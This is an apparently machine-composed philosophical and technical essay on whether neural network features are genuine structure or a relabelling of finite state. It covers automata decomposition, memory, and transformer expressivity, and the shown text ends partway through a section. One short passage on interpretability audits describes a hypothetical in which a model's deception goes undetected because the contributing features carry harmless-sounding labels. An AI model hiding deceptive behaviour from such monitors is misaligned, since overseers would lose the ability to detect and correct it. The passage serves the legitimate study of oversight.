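# Whether the internal features of neural networks are real structure or a relabelling of finite state

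## The question and the basic concepts

A digital computer has finitely many parts, each with finitely many conditions that matter to its working, so the machine has a finite number of possible states. Programmers usually describe it as a program that acts on symbols in memory, but they could in principle describe it as a very long list of states with a rule for which state follows which. Since at least the 1980s, philosophers have disputed whether talk of programs and symbols captures something in the machine or is only convenient. The dispute now extends to artificial neural networks, where researchers report "features" that stand for properties such as grammatical number.

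The question arises even for a very small machine, such as a counter with one button and two switches, A and B, each set to 0 or 1. Each press of the button runs two instructions in order: if A is 1, flip B; then flip A. Starting from (0, 0), the pair (A, B) goes through (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then returns to (0, 0). An engineer would say that the device counts presses in binary, with the ones in A and the twos in B, and that the first instruction does the carrying.

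The same device can be described by numbering the four conditions 1 to 4 and drawing an arrow from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, from 3 to 4 and from 4 back to 1. Each press follows one arrow. This description has no switches, no carrying and no program apart from the arrows, yet it gives the right next state every time. The two descriptions always agree about what the device will do next, but that doesn't settle whether both are true, because the description with switches includes the further claim that the device has two parts which vary separately and that one of them affects the other.

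A language model can raise the same puzzle. After the words "the men in the park", a competent model continues with "are" rather than "is". In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied how Pythia-70M, a small open model, does this. They reported internal features that they labelled "plural noun", "plural matrix subject" (the subject of the main clause) and "generate a plural verb". When they removed these features from the model's internal state at a plural subject noun, the model produced singular verbs, and the reverse change produced plural ones. Two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, gave similar results. The matching singular features had less effect, so Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that Pythia-70M marks the plural and leaves the singular unmarked. That is a claim about how the network is organised, not only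 how it behaves. But the network's internal state is a list of numbers computed by fixed rules from earlier lists, and nobody built in a part to represent a plural subject. Either the network has such a part anyway, or the researchers have imposed a division on a state that has none of its own.

### Terms for machines and networks

A *state* is the complete condition of a system at one moment, at the level of detail the description uses. For example, the counter is in one state when A is at 1 and B is at 0. A *global state* is that condition treated as a single item, without parts. Almost every description of a computer groups finer states together. *Generalized Reversible Computing* (2018) gives an example with twelve physical states grouped into three computational states, which have three, five and four members. In a real counter, "A is at 1" covers an enormous number of arrangements of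 the switch's atoms.

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed, finite set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the input. The counter is a finite automaton with four states and two possible inputs, press and no press. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, a *Turing machine* manipulates discrete symbols on an unlimited tape by following finitely many instructions. For example, a Turing machine can move along a row of 1s of any length and write one more at the end. *Memory* is the part of a system that holds values for fixed rules to read and change later. Switch B is memory because its value changes while the instruction for flipping it stays the same. The *symbolic level* is a description of a system in terms of symbols and the rules that operate on them, above the level of its physical states.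 Saying that the counter added one to three and returned to zero describes it at the symbolic level.

An *activation* is the number that a unit in a neural network takes while processing an input. For example, a unit might have the value 2.7 at the word "men". A *layer* is a group of units at the same stage of processing. In a simple network, the third layer takes the second layer's activations as input. A *feature* is a property that researchers say a network represents by a unit, or by a direction or region in the space of its activations. For example, "the subject is plural" could be a feature if activations shift along one direction whenever the subject is plural. Usage varies a good deal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits among the things called features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the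 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the word for the geometric structure itself, provided it both predicts the concept and has a causal bearing on it.

A *probe* is a small model trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations, such as one that takes the activations at "men" and returns "plural". An *intervention* is a deliberate change inside a system, such as setting switch B to 1 by hand or deleting the plural features at "men", after which the system runs on as usual. A successful probe shows that the information is available in the activations, but the network may not use it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that some of the features on plural nouns in Pythia-70M had no effect on the verb when altered. An intervention provides evidence of use through its effect on the output. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*,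 Hao and Linzen (2023) found that changing the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, along certain directions shifted its choice of verb form in a predictable way. They add that their method could never prove that a model does not use a linear encoding of subject number.

### Renaming, dividing and giving meaning

Three operations pass under the name of redescription, and arguments about one of them often slide into conclusions about another.

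The simplest relabelling renames whole states. Renaming the counter's four states from 1, 2, 3 and 4 to Spring, Summer, Autumn and Winter still leaves four states in a ring.

The same states can also be divided into different parts. The table shows the counter's original switches, A and B, beside another pair of two-valued cells, P and Q. P has the value of B, and Q is 1 when A and B differ.

| State | A | B | P | Q |
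|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In terms of P and Q, the machine has a different program. At each press, P takes the old value of Q, and Q takes the opposite of the old value of P. These rules involve no carrying and no "if". Four states can be divided into two two-valued cells in exactly three ways, ignoring the order of the cells and which value is called 0 (the remaining way pairs A with Q). Each division is formally a renaming, since it gives every state a new name, which is perhaps why people confuse dividing states into cells with simply renaming them. But the names a division gives are pairs, and the rules use the two halves of each pair.

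Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example closer to the scientific cases. A circuit receives four items and computes whether the first two are related in the same way (alike or different) as the last two. One version computes "the first two are alike", then "the last two are alike", and compares the answers. Another computes "the first two are alike" and computes the final answer directly from all four items. The second version has no variable for "the last two are alike", but comparing its two variables recovers that value. So a one-to-one function maps the complete states of one circuit to those of the other. Interventions also carry over, but to imitate fixing one variable in the first circuit, an experimenter may have to replace the rules of two variables in the second.

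In a network this kind of redivision is a change of coordinates. Solinsky and Pakhomov imagine a system that encodes "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). If all the steps are linear, one can convert it into a system where "noun" is (0.5, −3, 2), "singular" is (1.5, 7, 4) and "animal" is (6, −2.5, 1), with no change in outward behaviour. Only in the first system does each position in the list have its own meaning. The conversion is relabelling if it changes only the coordinates used to describe the network. If it changes the weights, the result is strictly a new network with the same behaviour. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which somewhat favour the original positions, though Solinsky and Pakhomov note that many units still respond to several unrelated things.

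The remaining operation changes what the parts mean without changing the parts or their states. An electronic gate whose output is high only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage means true, and "or" if high voltage means false. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) reports a more extreme example from Alexander Lerchner, a critic of computational theories of consciousness, in which the same run of voltages can stand for Beethoven's Fifth or for stock-market prices. Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle*, the internal item that does the representing, from its *content*, what it stands for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports an argument that confusion about the word "feature" comes from mixing up the two. Two researchers may identify the same direction in a network's activations and agree on every effect of changing it,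 yet disagree about whether it stands for a plural subject or an upcoming plural verb.

Different disputes concern different operations. Whether the symbolic level adds anything to a bare list of states depends on what is left once only the naming of whole states is fixed. Hilary Putnam's argument that an ordinary object such as a rock runs any program also uses undivided states, which the arguer can group and name freely. The dispute over whether a network carries out one algorithm rather than another is about how states are divided, and a 2025 theorem that matches networks to any algorithm for their task concerns this dispute. The old dispute over whether a computer's symbols are about anything concerns meaning. Theories of computation also disagree about the role of meaning. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the semantic account, only states that represent something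 count as computational, while the mechanistic account defines computation without appeal to meaning.

### Where the structure lies

Realists hold that the structure is in the system. On David Chalmers's influential account from the 1990s, a physical system runs a computation if its causal relations mirror those of the computation and each component of the computation corresponds to a separate physical part. The counter passes this test when described by A and B, which are switches in different places, but fails when described by P and Q, because P is one of the switches and Q involves both. Ma and Kanai, who write about consciousness, concede more to the sceptic. They accept that every scientific description involves a choice of variables and boundaries, and that calling a certain voltage "1" is a convention, but hold that whether that voltage opens the next gate is not. They therefore look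 for properties that stay the same under any structure-preserving relabelling of the variables and that appear in how the system responds to intervention. For neural networks, realists can cite the experiments on verbs. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) judges that interventions of this kind "go a long way" towards establishing that language models represent syntactic features.

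Sceptics hold that the structure is in the observer's map. John Searle argued in 1992 that whether a system implements a computation depends on how someone interprets it. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) extend this argument to the mechanistic account. They argue that attributing a computation requires choosing what counts as a state, where the system ends and how to map one description onto the other, and that the physical facts alone do not settle these choices. They accept that a mechanism limits the acceptable maps, but deny that it removes the need for someone to choose one. *When does a physical system compute?* (2013) ties computing to use, in which someone encodes an abstract problem in a physical system, lets the system evolve and decodes the result. A sceptic can agree that the counter's switches move as they do and still doubt that the device, taken by itself,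 is adding. A realist could share a narrower doubt about networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) objects that the features researchers extract with sparse autoencoders, models that rebuild activations from a few items of a large learned dictionary, are not the only possible decomposition of a network's activity. *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (2024) uses the term "interpretational ambiguity" for the general problem that one physical system can have several computational descriptions, with no obvious way to tell which is correct.

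A third group holds that some maps are better than others for a stated purpose. Geiger and colleagues accept that a system implements an algorithm whenever its states can be redivided and then grouped so that the system and the algorithm respond alike to corresponding interventions, but they deny that all such matches are explanatory. If the aim is to account for one fixed piece of behaviour in one system, they find it hard to see what more anyone could demand. But many of the matches are useless for predicting what the system will do with new inputs or after further training, and the useful ones involve parts "native to how the system works". In the counter example, a technician replacing a broken switch needs A and B, while P and Q suit someone who wants to verify that successive states never differ in more than one value.

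All three camps can accept the phrase about native parts, but they interpret it differently. A realist will take it as an admission that the structure is real, because something in the network must explain why one map predicts better than another. A sceptic will answer that prediction is a human purpose and that the ranking of maps changes with the purpose.

### What rests on the answer

People already use internal features to check models and to change them. Barez and colleagues list monitoring activations for lying or hallucination, auditing for hidden misbehaviour, editing stored knowledge, and steering, which pushes activations along a chosen direction while the model runs. The philosophical question may matter less for changing a model, because one can test whether the change had the intended effect. A direction that makes a model refuse more or fewer requests is useful even if, as Barez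 and colleagues caution, it is not the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

Checking a model depends more on how it is divided into features, especially when the check finds that something is absent. In one hypothetical case, a safety team examines the thousand features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer, although features with harmless-sounding labels were contributing all along. A realist would say the team missed something that was there to find. A sceptic would add that the finding of "no deception feature" applied only to one dictionary of features. On the purpose-relative view, the team first has to say which future behaviour its features are supposed to predict.

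The problem also arises in careful work on real networks. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers reverse-engineered small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A 2023 analysis proposed one algorithm. A 2024 analysis argued that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a 2025 paper found both incomplete and offered a broader account covering both. The survey lists whether such a series should end in a single correct description as one of the field's open problems.

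## How finite memory turns a computer into a single state machine

A small computer might have ten cells, each holding 0 or 1, and a head that stands over one cell at a time. A control unit with four states operates the head. At each step it reads the cell under the head, writes a 0 or a 1 there, moves the head one cell left or right, and then enters a new control state or stays in the same one. The cells form a ring, so the head never runs off an end. The machine never halts. Its program needs one entry for each combination of control state and symbol read, or 4 × 2 = 8 entries. One entry might be "in state 2, on reading 1, write 0, move right, and go to state 3."

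The same machine is also a finite automaton. Its global state consists of the control state, the position of the head and the contents of all ten cells, so there are 4 × 10 × 2^10 = 40,960 global states. A flat table with one row for each global state lists its successor, as the ring of arrows did for the two-switch counter.

Adding an eleventh cell to the ring leaves the program unchanged but increases the flat table to 4 × 11 × 2^11 = 90,112 rows. Every old row also changes, because each global state now includes the content of the new cell.

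| Cells | Program entries | Rows in the flat table | Rows covered by each program entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 40,960 | 5,120 |
| 11 | 8 | 90,112 | 11,264 |
| 20 | 8 | 83,886,080 | 10,485,760 |
| 100 | 8 | about 5 × 10^32 | about 6 × 10^31 |

The entry for state 2 and symbol 1 applies wherever the head is and whatever the other nine cells contain, so it covers 10 × 2^9 = 5,120 rows.

The flat table makes it easier than the program does to see that a machine with 40,960 global states and no outside input must return to an earlier global state within 40,960 steps, and then loop forever. Running it for 40,960 steps is therefore enough to find out whether it will ever reach a given condition. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method settles such questions for machines with unlimited tape. Marvin Minsky discussed the finite case in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967)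 and warned against giving it much weight. A machine with a million two-valued parts has 2^1,000,000 states, a number of about 300,000 digits, so it could run for longer than anyone could wait before repeating a state.

### Trading control states for tape symbols

The four control states carry information about the past, as the ten cells do. *The External Tape Hypothesis*, Wells's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, gives the example of a Turing machine, taken from Minsky's book, that checks whether brackets match. The machine moves right until it finds a closing bracket, writes an X over it and enters a new control state, in which it moves left looking for an opening bracket. It enters that state only after meeting a closing bracket, so being in the state records that it has met one. Wells calls this "control" memory, to distinguish it from the memory on the tape.

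Shannon (1956) showed that adding tape symbols can reduce the number of control states in any Turing machine to two. His method converts a machine with n control states and m symbols into an equivalent one with two control states and at most 4mn + m symbols. The new alphabet keeps the m old symbols and adds up to 4mn composite ones, each recording an old symbol, an old control state, one of two directions, and whether the cell is currently sending or receiving information. With only two states, the new control can carry very little information when the head moves to the next cell. The head therefore moves back and forth between the two neighbouring cells, lowering a count in one and raising it in the other, until it has transferred the number of the old control state.

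For a program with four states and two symbols, Shannon's two-state construction allows up to 34 symbols, so the table has room for 68 entries instead of 8. Each step of the original machine takes several steps on the new one. This is more than relabelling, because the construction produces a different machine that does the same job.

A designer can also reduce the number of symbols by adding states. Each symbol becomes a short block of binary cells, and the control needs extra states to read the block. Wolfram Science's *History [of universal Turing machines]* gives the example of Minsky's 1962 universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine from a description on its tape. It had seven states and four symbols. Converting it to two symbols in this way gives 43 states, which raises the product of states and symbols from 28 to 86.

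Shannon's result means that the task alone doesn't determine the boundary between control and memory. But the number of states and the number of symbols can't both be made arbitrarily small. In the 1980s and 1990s Yurii Rogozhin found universal machines with 24 states and 2 symbols, 10 and 3, 7 and 4, 5 and 5, 4 and 6, 3 and 10, and 2 and 18. The machines with fewer states use more symbols, and the product of the two numbers stays between 24 and 48. These were the smallest universal machines then known, though this doesn't prove that smaller ones are impossible. Shannon did prove that a universal machine of the standard kind needs more than one control state. The number of possible programs is also limited. With n states and m symbols, each of the mn entries in a machine's table offers 2mn choices of what to write, where to move and which state to enter, so there are only (2mn)^(mn) programs.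 For the machine with four states and two symbols, that is 16^8, or about 4.3 billion.

A finite control can represent every configuration of a finite tape in its own states, which it can't do for an unlimited tape. Doing this produces the 40,960-row table, from which some people conclude that a real computer has no memory distinct from its state.

### From a finite number of states to no memory

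The argument is that every physical computer is a finite automaton because it has finitely many global states. A finite automaton's only memory is its current state so, on this view, talk of cells, symbols and stored values is a convenience that adds nothing to the list of states.

The definition of a finite automaton mentions states, inputs and transitions but no separate store, so it fits devices that have a store as well as devices that don't. Teaching texts can seem to supply the middle step by saying otherwise. According to *Turing Machines*, a course text from the University of Denver, a finite state machine "does not have memory", and this is why it cannot recognise matched nested brackets. That is a fair remark about the mathematical model, but a device that fits the model can still have memory, just as it can have switches, which the definition doesn't mention either.

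Wells accepts the finite description of neural networks but keeps the distinction between control and memory by placing it at the boundary between organism and environment. A network of n units, each with k possible levels of activity, has up to k^n states, so ten units with four levels give about a million. Wells argues that once training stops and the connections stay fixed, the network is a finite automaton, which uses the same states for control and memory, and that training turns one automaton into another. He hypothesises that the brain corresponds to the control of a Turing machine, and the surroundings, including anything written on paper, correspond to the tape. He cites Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, whose 1943 paper credited idealised nerve nets with the power of a Turing machine only if they were supplied with a tape and the means to scan it and move along it.

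Linguists faced a version of this argument earlier. A speaker's brain is finite and nobody follows sentences nested fifty deep, so in principle a finite list could describe everything a speaker can do. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky responded by separating competence, the speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, what the speaker can do with limited memory and attention. The distinction is usually compared to arithmetic. A person who knows how to multiply can handle only small numbers in their head but much larger ones on paper, using the same rules.

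Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn turned this into an argument about design in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They pointed out that you can add memory to a conventional computer without changing its program. Adding memory to a finite automaton, or to a typical network of the time, means adding states or units, which changes the connections that do the computing. They concluded that such networks could not explain an open-ended ability like understanding new sentences. A sceptic can reply that nobody has ever displayed an unlimited ability, so there may be no such ability to explain.

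In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), C. R. Gallistel and Adam King argue that the brain must have a read-write memory, a store that carries values forward in time in a form that a fixed procedure can use. They rely on cases such as the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then heads straight home, so it must keep a running estimate of its position. The possible positions are finite in number if measured coarsely enough, but there are far too many for the ant to have a ready-made state and response for each. The sceptic's reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn doesn't apply to this argument, which requires only a large number of possibilities, not an infinite one.

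### What the flat table leaves out

The program in the opening example is more compact than the flat table by a factor of 5,120. Wells's bracket example is a reason to be cautious about treating this compactness as a sign of something in the machine rather than only of a good notation. His Turing machine handles nesting to any depth with three control states and a table of ten entries. A finite automaton that counts open brackets needs 51 states to handle nesting up to fifty deep, and another state for each further level. But the automaton is faster. For a string of fifty opening brackets followed by fifty closing ones, it makes 100 transitions, while the Turing machine makes 5,302 by Wells's formula of 2(k + 1)^2 + 2k for depth k. (The thesis mistakenly gives 2,701.) A designer who knew that nesting would never exceed fifty could sensibly prefer the automaton.

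The automaton's 51 states follow a pattern, since an opening bracket raises the count by one and a closing bracket lowers it by one. An engineer could build the device with 51 separate lamps, or with six bits that store the count in binary and a circuit that adds or subtracts one. The table of 51 states describes both devices correctly, but it omits how each one computes the next state.

The reuse of one rule on many values shows the omission more clearly. Two machines can both follow the 40,960-row table but be built differently. The first has ten cells and a head whose control has eight entries. The second has 40,960 lamps, exactly one of which is lit at any time, and a separate wire from each lamp to its successor. The machines behave identically until someone alters them. If a technician changes one entry in the first machine's control, 5,120 rows change together, in a way the technician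 could have worked out beforehand. Cutting one wire in the second machine disrupts only one row. A technician can therefore test whether a machine applies one rule to many stored values by altering its parts, and only the first machine does.

Only a tiny fraction of possible tables can be generated by a program this compact. The number of ways to assign a successor to each of 40,960 states has about 189,000 digits, and only 4.3 billion eight-entry programs exist, so a table drawn at random would almost certainly have no such program behind it. It is therefore hard to argue that an observer could have read the eight entries into any machine at all. A different small program, with the cells drawn elsewhere, might still do as well, as P and Q did for the two-switch counter. The theory of decomposing automata addresses how much the pattern of transitions fixes by itself.

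The two workshops' machines differ again when memory is added. One can take an eleventh cell as an extra part, with no change to its control, while the other needs 90,112 lamps and complete rewiring. Noosphere89 (2025) treats this difference as central in *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Noosphere89 argues that a physical computer counts as equivalent to a Turing machine because the program sets no limit on memory, even though physics does, and the same code would still work on a larger machine. A commenter, jbash, objected that every real computer is limited by its own design as well as by the size of the universe. A program for the 6502, a 1970s processor, can never use more than 64 kilobytes directly, because the processor identifies each memory location by a 16-bit address and there are only 65,536 such addresses.

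The objection is correct and shows that adding memory is not always as harmless as Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. It doesn't apply to the ring machine, but only because that machine's rules use instructions like "move right" and never refer to a cell by number. Still, the 6502 uses the same instructions with anywhere from one to sixty-four kilobytes of memory, and a defender of memory needs to claim no more than that. The sceptic's argument works only if finiteness alone rules out a separate store, but a finite machine can have a store that one fixed set of rules reads and writes over a wide but limited range of sizes. A sceptic can still argue that where to draw the line around the store is a choice, but that argument needs support other than finiteness.

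### Recurrent networks and the precision of numbers

A recurrent network reads a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, called the hidden state. After each token, it uses the same weights to compute a new list from the old list and the token. The hidden state therefore counts as memory, but there may be no separate control. The whole list determines both what the network retains and what it does next, which is the feature Wells stressed.

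A recurrent network of fixed size can store more in its activations if they are more precise. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that such a network can simulate any Turing machine if its activations can be arbitrary fractions. The network can store a whole tape in the digits of a number. For example, a pile holding 3 and 7 can be written as 0.37. Dividing by ten and adding 0.5 puts a 5 on top, giving 0.537. Multiplying by ten and removing the whole number takes the 5 off again. With unlimited digits, the pile can grow forever. If the machine rounds to three digits, putting another digit on top of 0.537 permanently loses the 7.

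Real networks round their numbers to a fixed number of bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, so it has at most 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^L texts of L tokens, and each token contributes log2(50,000), or about 15.6 bits. Beyond about 4,200 tokens (65,536 divided by 15.6), there are more texts than hidden states, so at least two different texts must leave the network in the same state, and it will then treat them alike whatever follows.

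The figure is a limit in principle, and real networks will fall short of it because training does not push them to use every bit of every number. But most strings of tokens are gibberish that no network needs to tell apart. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of plausible texts of length K at roughly T × b^(K−1), where T is the vocabulary size and b, which is far smaller, is the typical number of tokens that can sensibly come next. If b were 100, a value chosen only for illustration, the hidden state could in principle keep all plausible texts apart up to about 9,900 tokens. Either way, a single vector of fixed size cannot preserve every long text, which matters for the 2025 theorem that matches networks to algorithms because it assumes that activations preserve the whole input.

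A small fixed memory can still be enough for a task that goes on indefinitely. A machine needs only two states to determine whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s, a problem known as parity. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, trained LSTMs on this and other tasks. An LSTM is a recurrent network whose units include gates that control whether a stored value is kept, erased or added to. The training strings were up to 40 symbols long, and the test strings were 41 to 500. The LSTMs scored 100 per cent on parity in every run. This is good evidence that they had learned a rule they could apply repeatedly to a small stored value, because memorising the training strings would not have helped with longer ones.

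### What counts as memory in a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind almost all current language models, store their past differently. At every layer, the network computes a *key* and a *value* for each token. Later tokens use the key to determine whether the earlier token is relevant, and take in the value if it is. Attention is the mechanism that compares the keys and blends the values. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that this freed networks from having to compress all the earlier text into one hidden state. Software that runs a transformer on a growing text normally keeps the keys and values it has already computed, so the store grows with each token. If a model has 32 layers, with a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each at every layer, each token adds about half a megabyte.

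That is far more storage than the 16 bits that could identify a token. The extra bits add no further global states, because a given model always computes the same keys and values from the same text. A sequence of tokens is therefore enough to describe the state of a running transformer. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) uses this description to treat the model as a Markov chain, a system in which the present state fixes the probabilities of the next one. Each state is a text that fits into the model's context window, the longest stretch it can read at once. When the window is full, the oldest token drops out as a new one comes in.

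For a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, the chain has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. Zekri and colleagues prompted the model with every possible string and wrote out its full 14-by-14 table of transition probabilities. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, they estimated that the table would have about 10^9,632 non-zero entries. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* proposes restricting the contexts to plausible ones, but with a branching factor of 100 and GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, about 10^4,099 contexts remain.

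GPT-3 was trained on about 5 × 10^11 tokens, so almost none of these contexts appeared in its training data, yet it continues unfamiliar texts sensibly. Its 175 billion weights are far too few for a separate entry per context, so the same weights must be used for an immense number of states, just as each entry of the eight-entry program is used for 5,120 rows. The Markov chain doesn't show this sharing. Zekri and colleagues say that their construction applies to any model of this general type, whatever its internal structure, so the chain cannot be evidence that there is no internal structure. It also doesn't show what the shared structure is, or whether it consists of features in the sense that interpretability researchers intend.

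Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that one cannot add memory to a network without altering its connections. A transformer that reads a longer text adds keys and values to its store while its weights stay the same, so in this one respect it resembles a conventional computer. Kolaitis and Sengupta leave context length out of the parameters that define a transformer, because in the abstract model one transformer can process input of any length. They add that real windows have a large fixed limit, such as 256,000 tokens. Unlike a conventional computer, the network can read old keys and values and add new ones but cannot overwrite any. The store therefore meets part of the definition of memory given earlier, and meets the rest only in the loose sense that the model can write a correction later in the text.

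Under realistic assumptions, transformers are less powerful than finite automata, even though their memory grows without limit. Li and Cotterell proved this for transformers whose numbers have a fixed number of bits, whose attention blends earlier positions in the usual graded way, and in which each position draws only on those before it. These transformers recognise exactly the languages of *partially ordered* automata, which never re-enter a state once they have left it. Such an automaton can record that an "a" has occurred, because that fact never needs undoing. It cannot handle parity, which requires going back and forth between two states. It also cannot implement the two-switch counter, which returns to its starting state at every fourth press, or Wells's bracket automaton, whose count goes up and comes down again however shallow the nesting.

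The experiments fit the theorem. The best of fifteen transformer runs scored 52.1 per cent on parity, barely above guessing, and 83.4 per cent on brackets nested at most two deep, while the best LSTM runs scored 100 per cent on both. For every language in the predicted class, at least one transformer run was perfect at all lengths up to 500. Average scores were lower on some of these languages, down to 88.8 per cent, so a transformer that can represent the rule doesn't always learn it.

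The proof matches the test results but does not fully explain the failures. In the proof, the limit comes from rounding, which cuts small attention weights to zero, so attention covers only a bounded number of positions in very long strings. But Li and Cotterell note that their test strings were short enough for attention to cover every position. A large enough transformer can also handle any finite set of strings, so the poor scores at length 500 must reflect what training finds as well as what the architecture allows.

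What a transformer can compute in theory depends on how much numerical precision it is assumed to have. Kolaitis and Sengupta, surveying the field in August 2026, report that holding precision constant confines transformers to a weak class called AC0, the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and moderate size built from "and", "or" and "not" gates. Parity is the classic problem outside this class. Theorists therefore often let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length. This growth is slow, since a million tokens would need only about 20 bits if the number of bits equalled the base-2 logarithm, but no actual chip adds bits as the text gets longer. Like Chomsky's notion of competence, the assumption separates what the rules allow from what particular hardware can carry out, and anyone who thinks that only the hardware is real can object to both on the same grounds.

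The comparison with LSTMs suggests that counting global states or bits is a poor way to settle questions about memory. An LSTM solves parity at every length tested with a store of fixed size, while the transformer fails even though its store grows with each symbol. They differ in how their rules access what they have stored, and neither count measures that.

A transformer can also write down intermediate results as text and read them back, which is called chain-of-thought. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe this as making transformers strictly more powerful. *Autoregressive Large Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to a model that reads from the front of a string, which may be much longer than its window, and adds new tokens at the end, so that the string works as a circular queue. With a window of only two tokens, such a system can simulate any Turing machine. Nearly all of its memory is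 then in the string, outside what the network holds at any moment, much like the tape that McCulloch and Pitts had supplied to their nets. The network alone is a finite automaton responding to input, but the network and string together are a fixed set of rules working on an extendable memory. Bishop and Nasuto say the physical facts leave open where a system ends.

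## Structure that no renaming of states can remove

The physical facts may leave open where a system ends and what counts as one of its states. But once someone has settled those questions, the system has a definite set of transitions, and some properties of those transitions stay the same however the states are named. For example, the four states of the two-switch counter form a single ring under any names. Larger machines have less obvious properties that also survive renaming, and some of these concern the machines' parts.

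### Divisions that the transitions preserve

Engineers who build a finite automaton out of two-valued switches must give each state a code of 0s and 1s, and a poor choice of codes can greatly increase the wiring. In the early 1960s, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns looked for codes in which part of the code could change without reference to the rest. Their *Algebraic Structure Theory of Sequential Machines* (1966) gave the theory its standard form.

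The theory starts by dividing the states into blocks, with each state in exactly one block. Let δ(s, x) be the state that follows s on input x. A division is *preserved* if, whenever s and t share a block, δ(s, x) and δ(t, x) also share a block for every input x, though it may be a different block from the first. Someone who knows only the current block and the input can then predict the next block. Two trivial divisions are always preserved, one with every state in its own block and one with all the states in a single block.

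Renaming an automaton's states doesn't change whether states in the same block have successors in the same block. Yoeli (1963), in *Decompositions of Finite Automata*, calls two automata isomorphic if a one-to-one function h matches their states and h(δ(s, x)) = δ′(h(s), x), where δ and δ′ are their transition rules. If s and t share a block and their successors share a block, then h(s) and h(t) share the image of the first block under h, and their successors share the image of the second.

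A counter that returns to 0 after every six presses (a counter modulo 6) has two non-trivial preserved divisions. The table shows both, and a third division that is not preserved.

| State | Next state | Remainder modulo 2 | Remainder modulo 3 | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | lower |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | lower |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | lower |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | upper |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | upper |
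| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | upper |

Each press swaps the sets {0, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 5}. It also moves {0, 3} to {1, 4}, {1, 4} to {2, 5}, and {2, 5} back to {0, 3}. No two states have the same remainders when divided by 2 and by 3, so a two-state counter and a three-state counter, driven by the same button but not connected to each other, can together replace the original. The division into {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4, 5} fails because a press takes 0 and 1 to states in the lower half but takes 2 to the upper half. A designer could still build the counter with a switch that records the half, but that switch would need the rest of the state as an input.

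There are 203 ways to divide six states into blocks, and only these two non-trivial ones are preserved. If two states d steps apart share a block, so do the states that follow them after one press. Repeating this round the ring shows that the states in each block must be evenly spaced, at an interval that divides six. There are also 60 ways to arrange six states in a grid of two rows and three columns, ignoring the order of the rows and of the columns. The row and the column change independently in only one of them. An observer can use any of the 60 as a description, but that choice doesn't affect which one gives two separate counters.

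Gaži and Rovan (2007) state the general condition in *Assisted Problem Solving and Decompositions of Finite Automata*, adapting it from Hartmanis and Stearns. An automaton splits into two smaller ones running in parallel if and only if it has two non-trivial preserved divisions such that no two distinct states share a block in both.

### The carry in a counter modulo 4

A counter modulo 4 fails this condition. A parallel split requires two non-trivial preserved divisions, and the counter has only one, into {0, 2} and {1, 3}. Cycle lengths also rule out a split. Each smaller machine would have at most three states, so it would settle into a cycle of one, two or three presses. A pair of them could then repeat every one, two, three or six presses, but not every four, as the counter does.

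The counter does split into two parts if one of them can affect the other. The low digit changes at every press, regardless of the high digit, but the high digit changes only when the low digit is 1, so it needs a carry from the low digit. Automata theorists call this one-way arrangement a *cascade*, and Yoeli proves that any preserved division gives one. The front machine tracks the block. The rear machine receives the input and the current block, tracks the position within the block, and needs only as many states as the largest block contains.

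The two-switch counter has the same transitions. Switch A is its low digit, and of the four cells A, B, P and Q, only A gives a preserved division. P and Q each get their next value from the other, so they form a loop in which neither can run alone. Every way of dividing the four states into two cells without a loop includes A. The other cell can be B, which changes when A is 1, or Q, which changes when A is 0. So the transitions determine the low digit but not the high one. The earlier comparison favoured A and B because they were switches in separate places, but A's independence from the other cell follows from the transitions alone, whatever the hardware.

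### The smallest automaton for a task

A counter modulo 4 could operate a lamp that must light whenever the number of presses so far is even, but it would have twice as many states as the task requires. In the late 1950s John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed how to work out the required number of states from the task alone.

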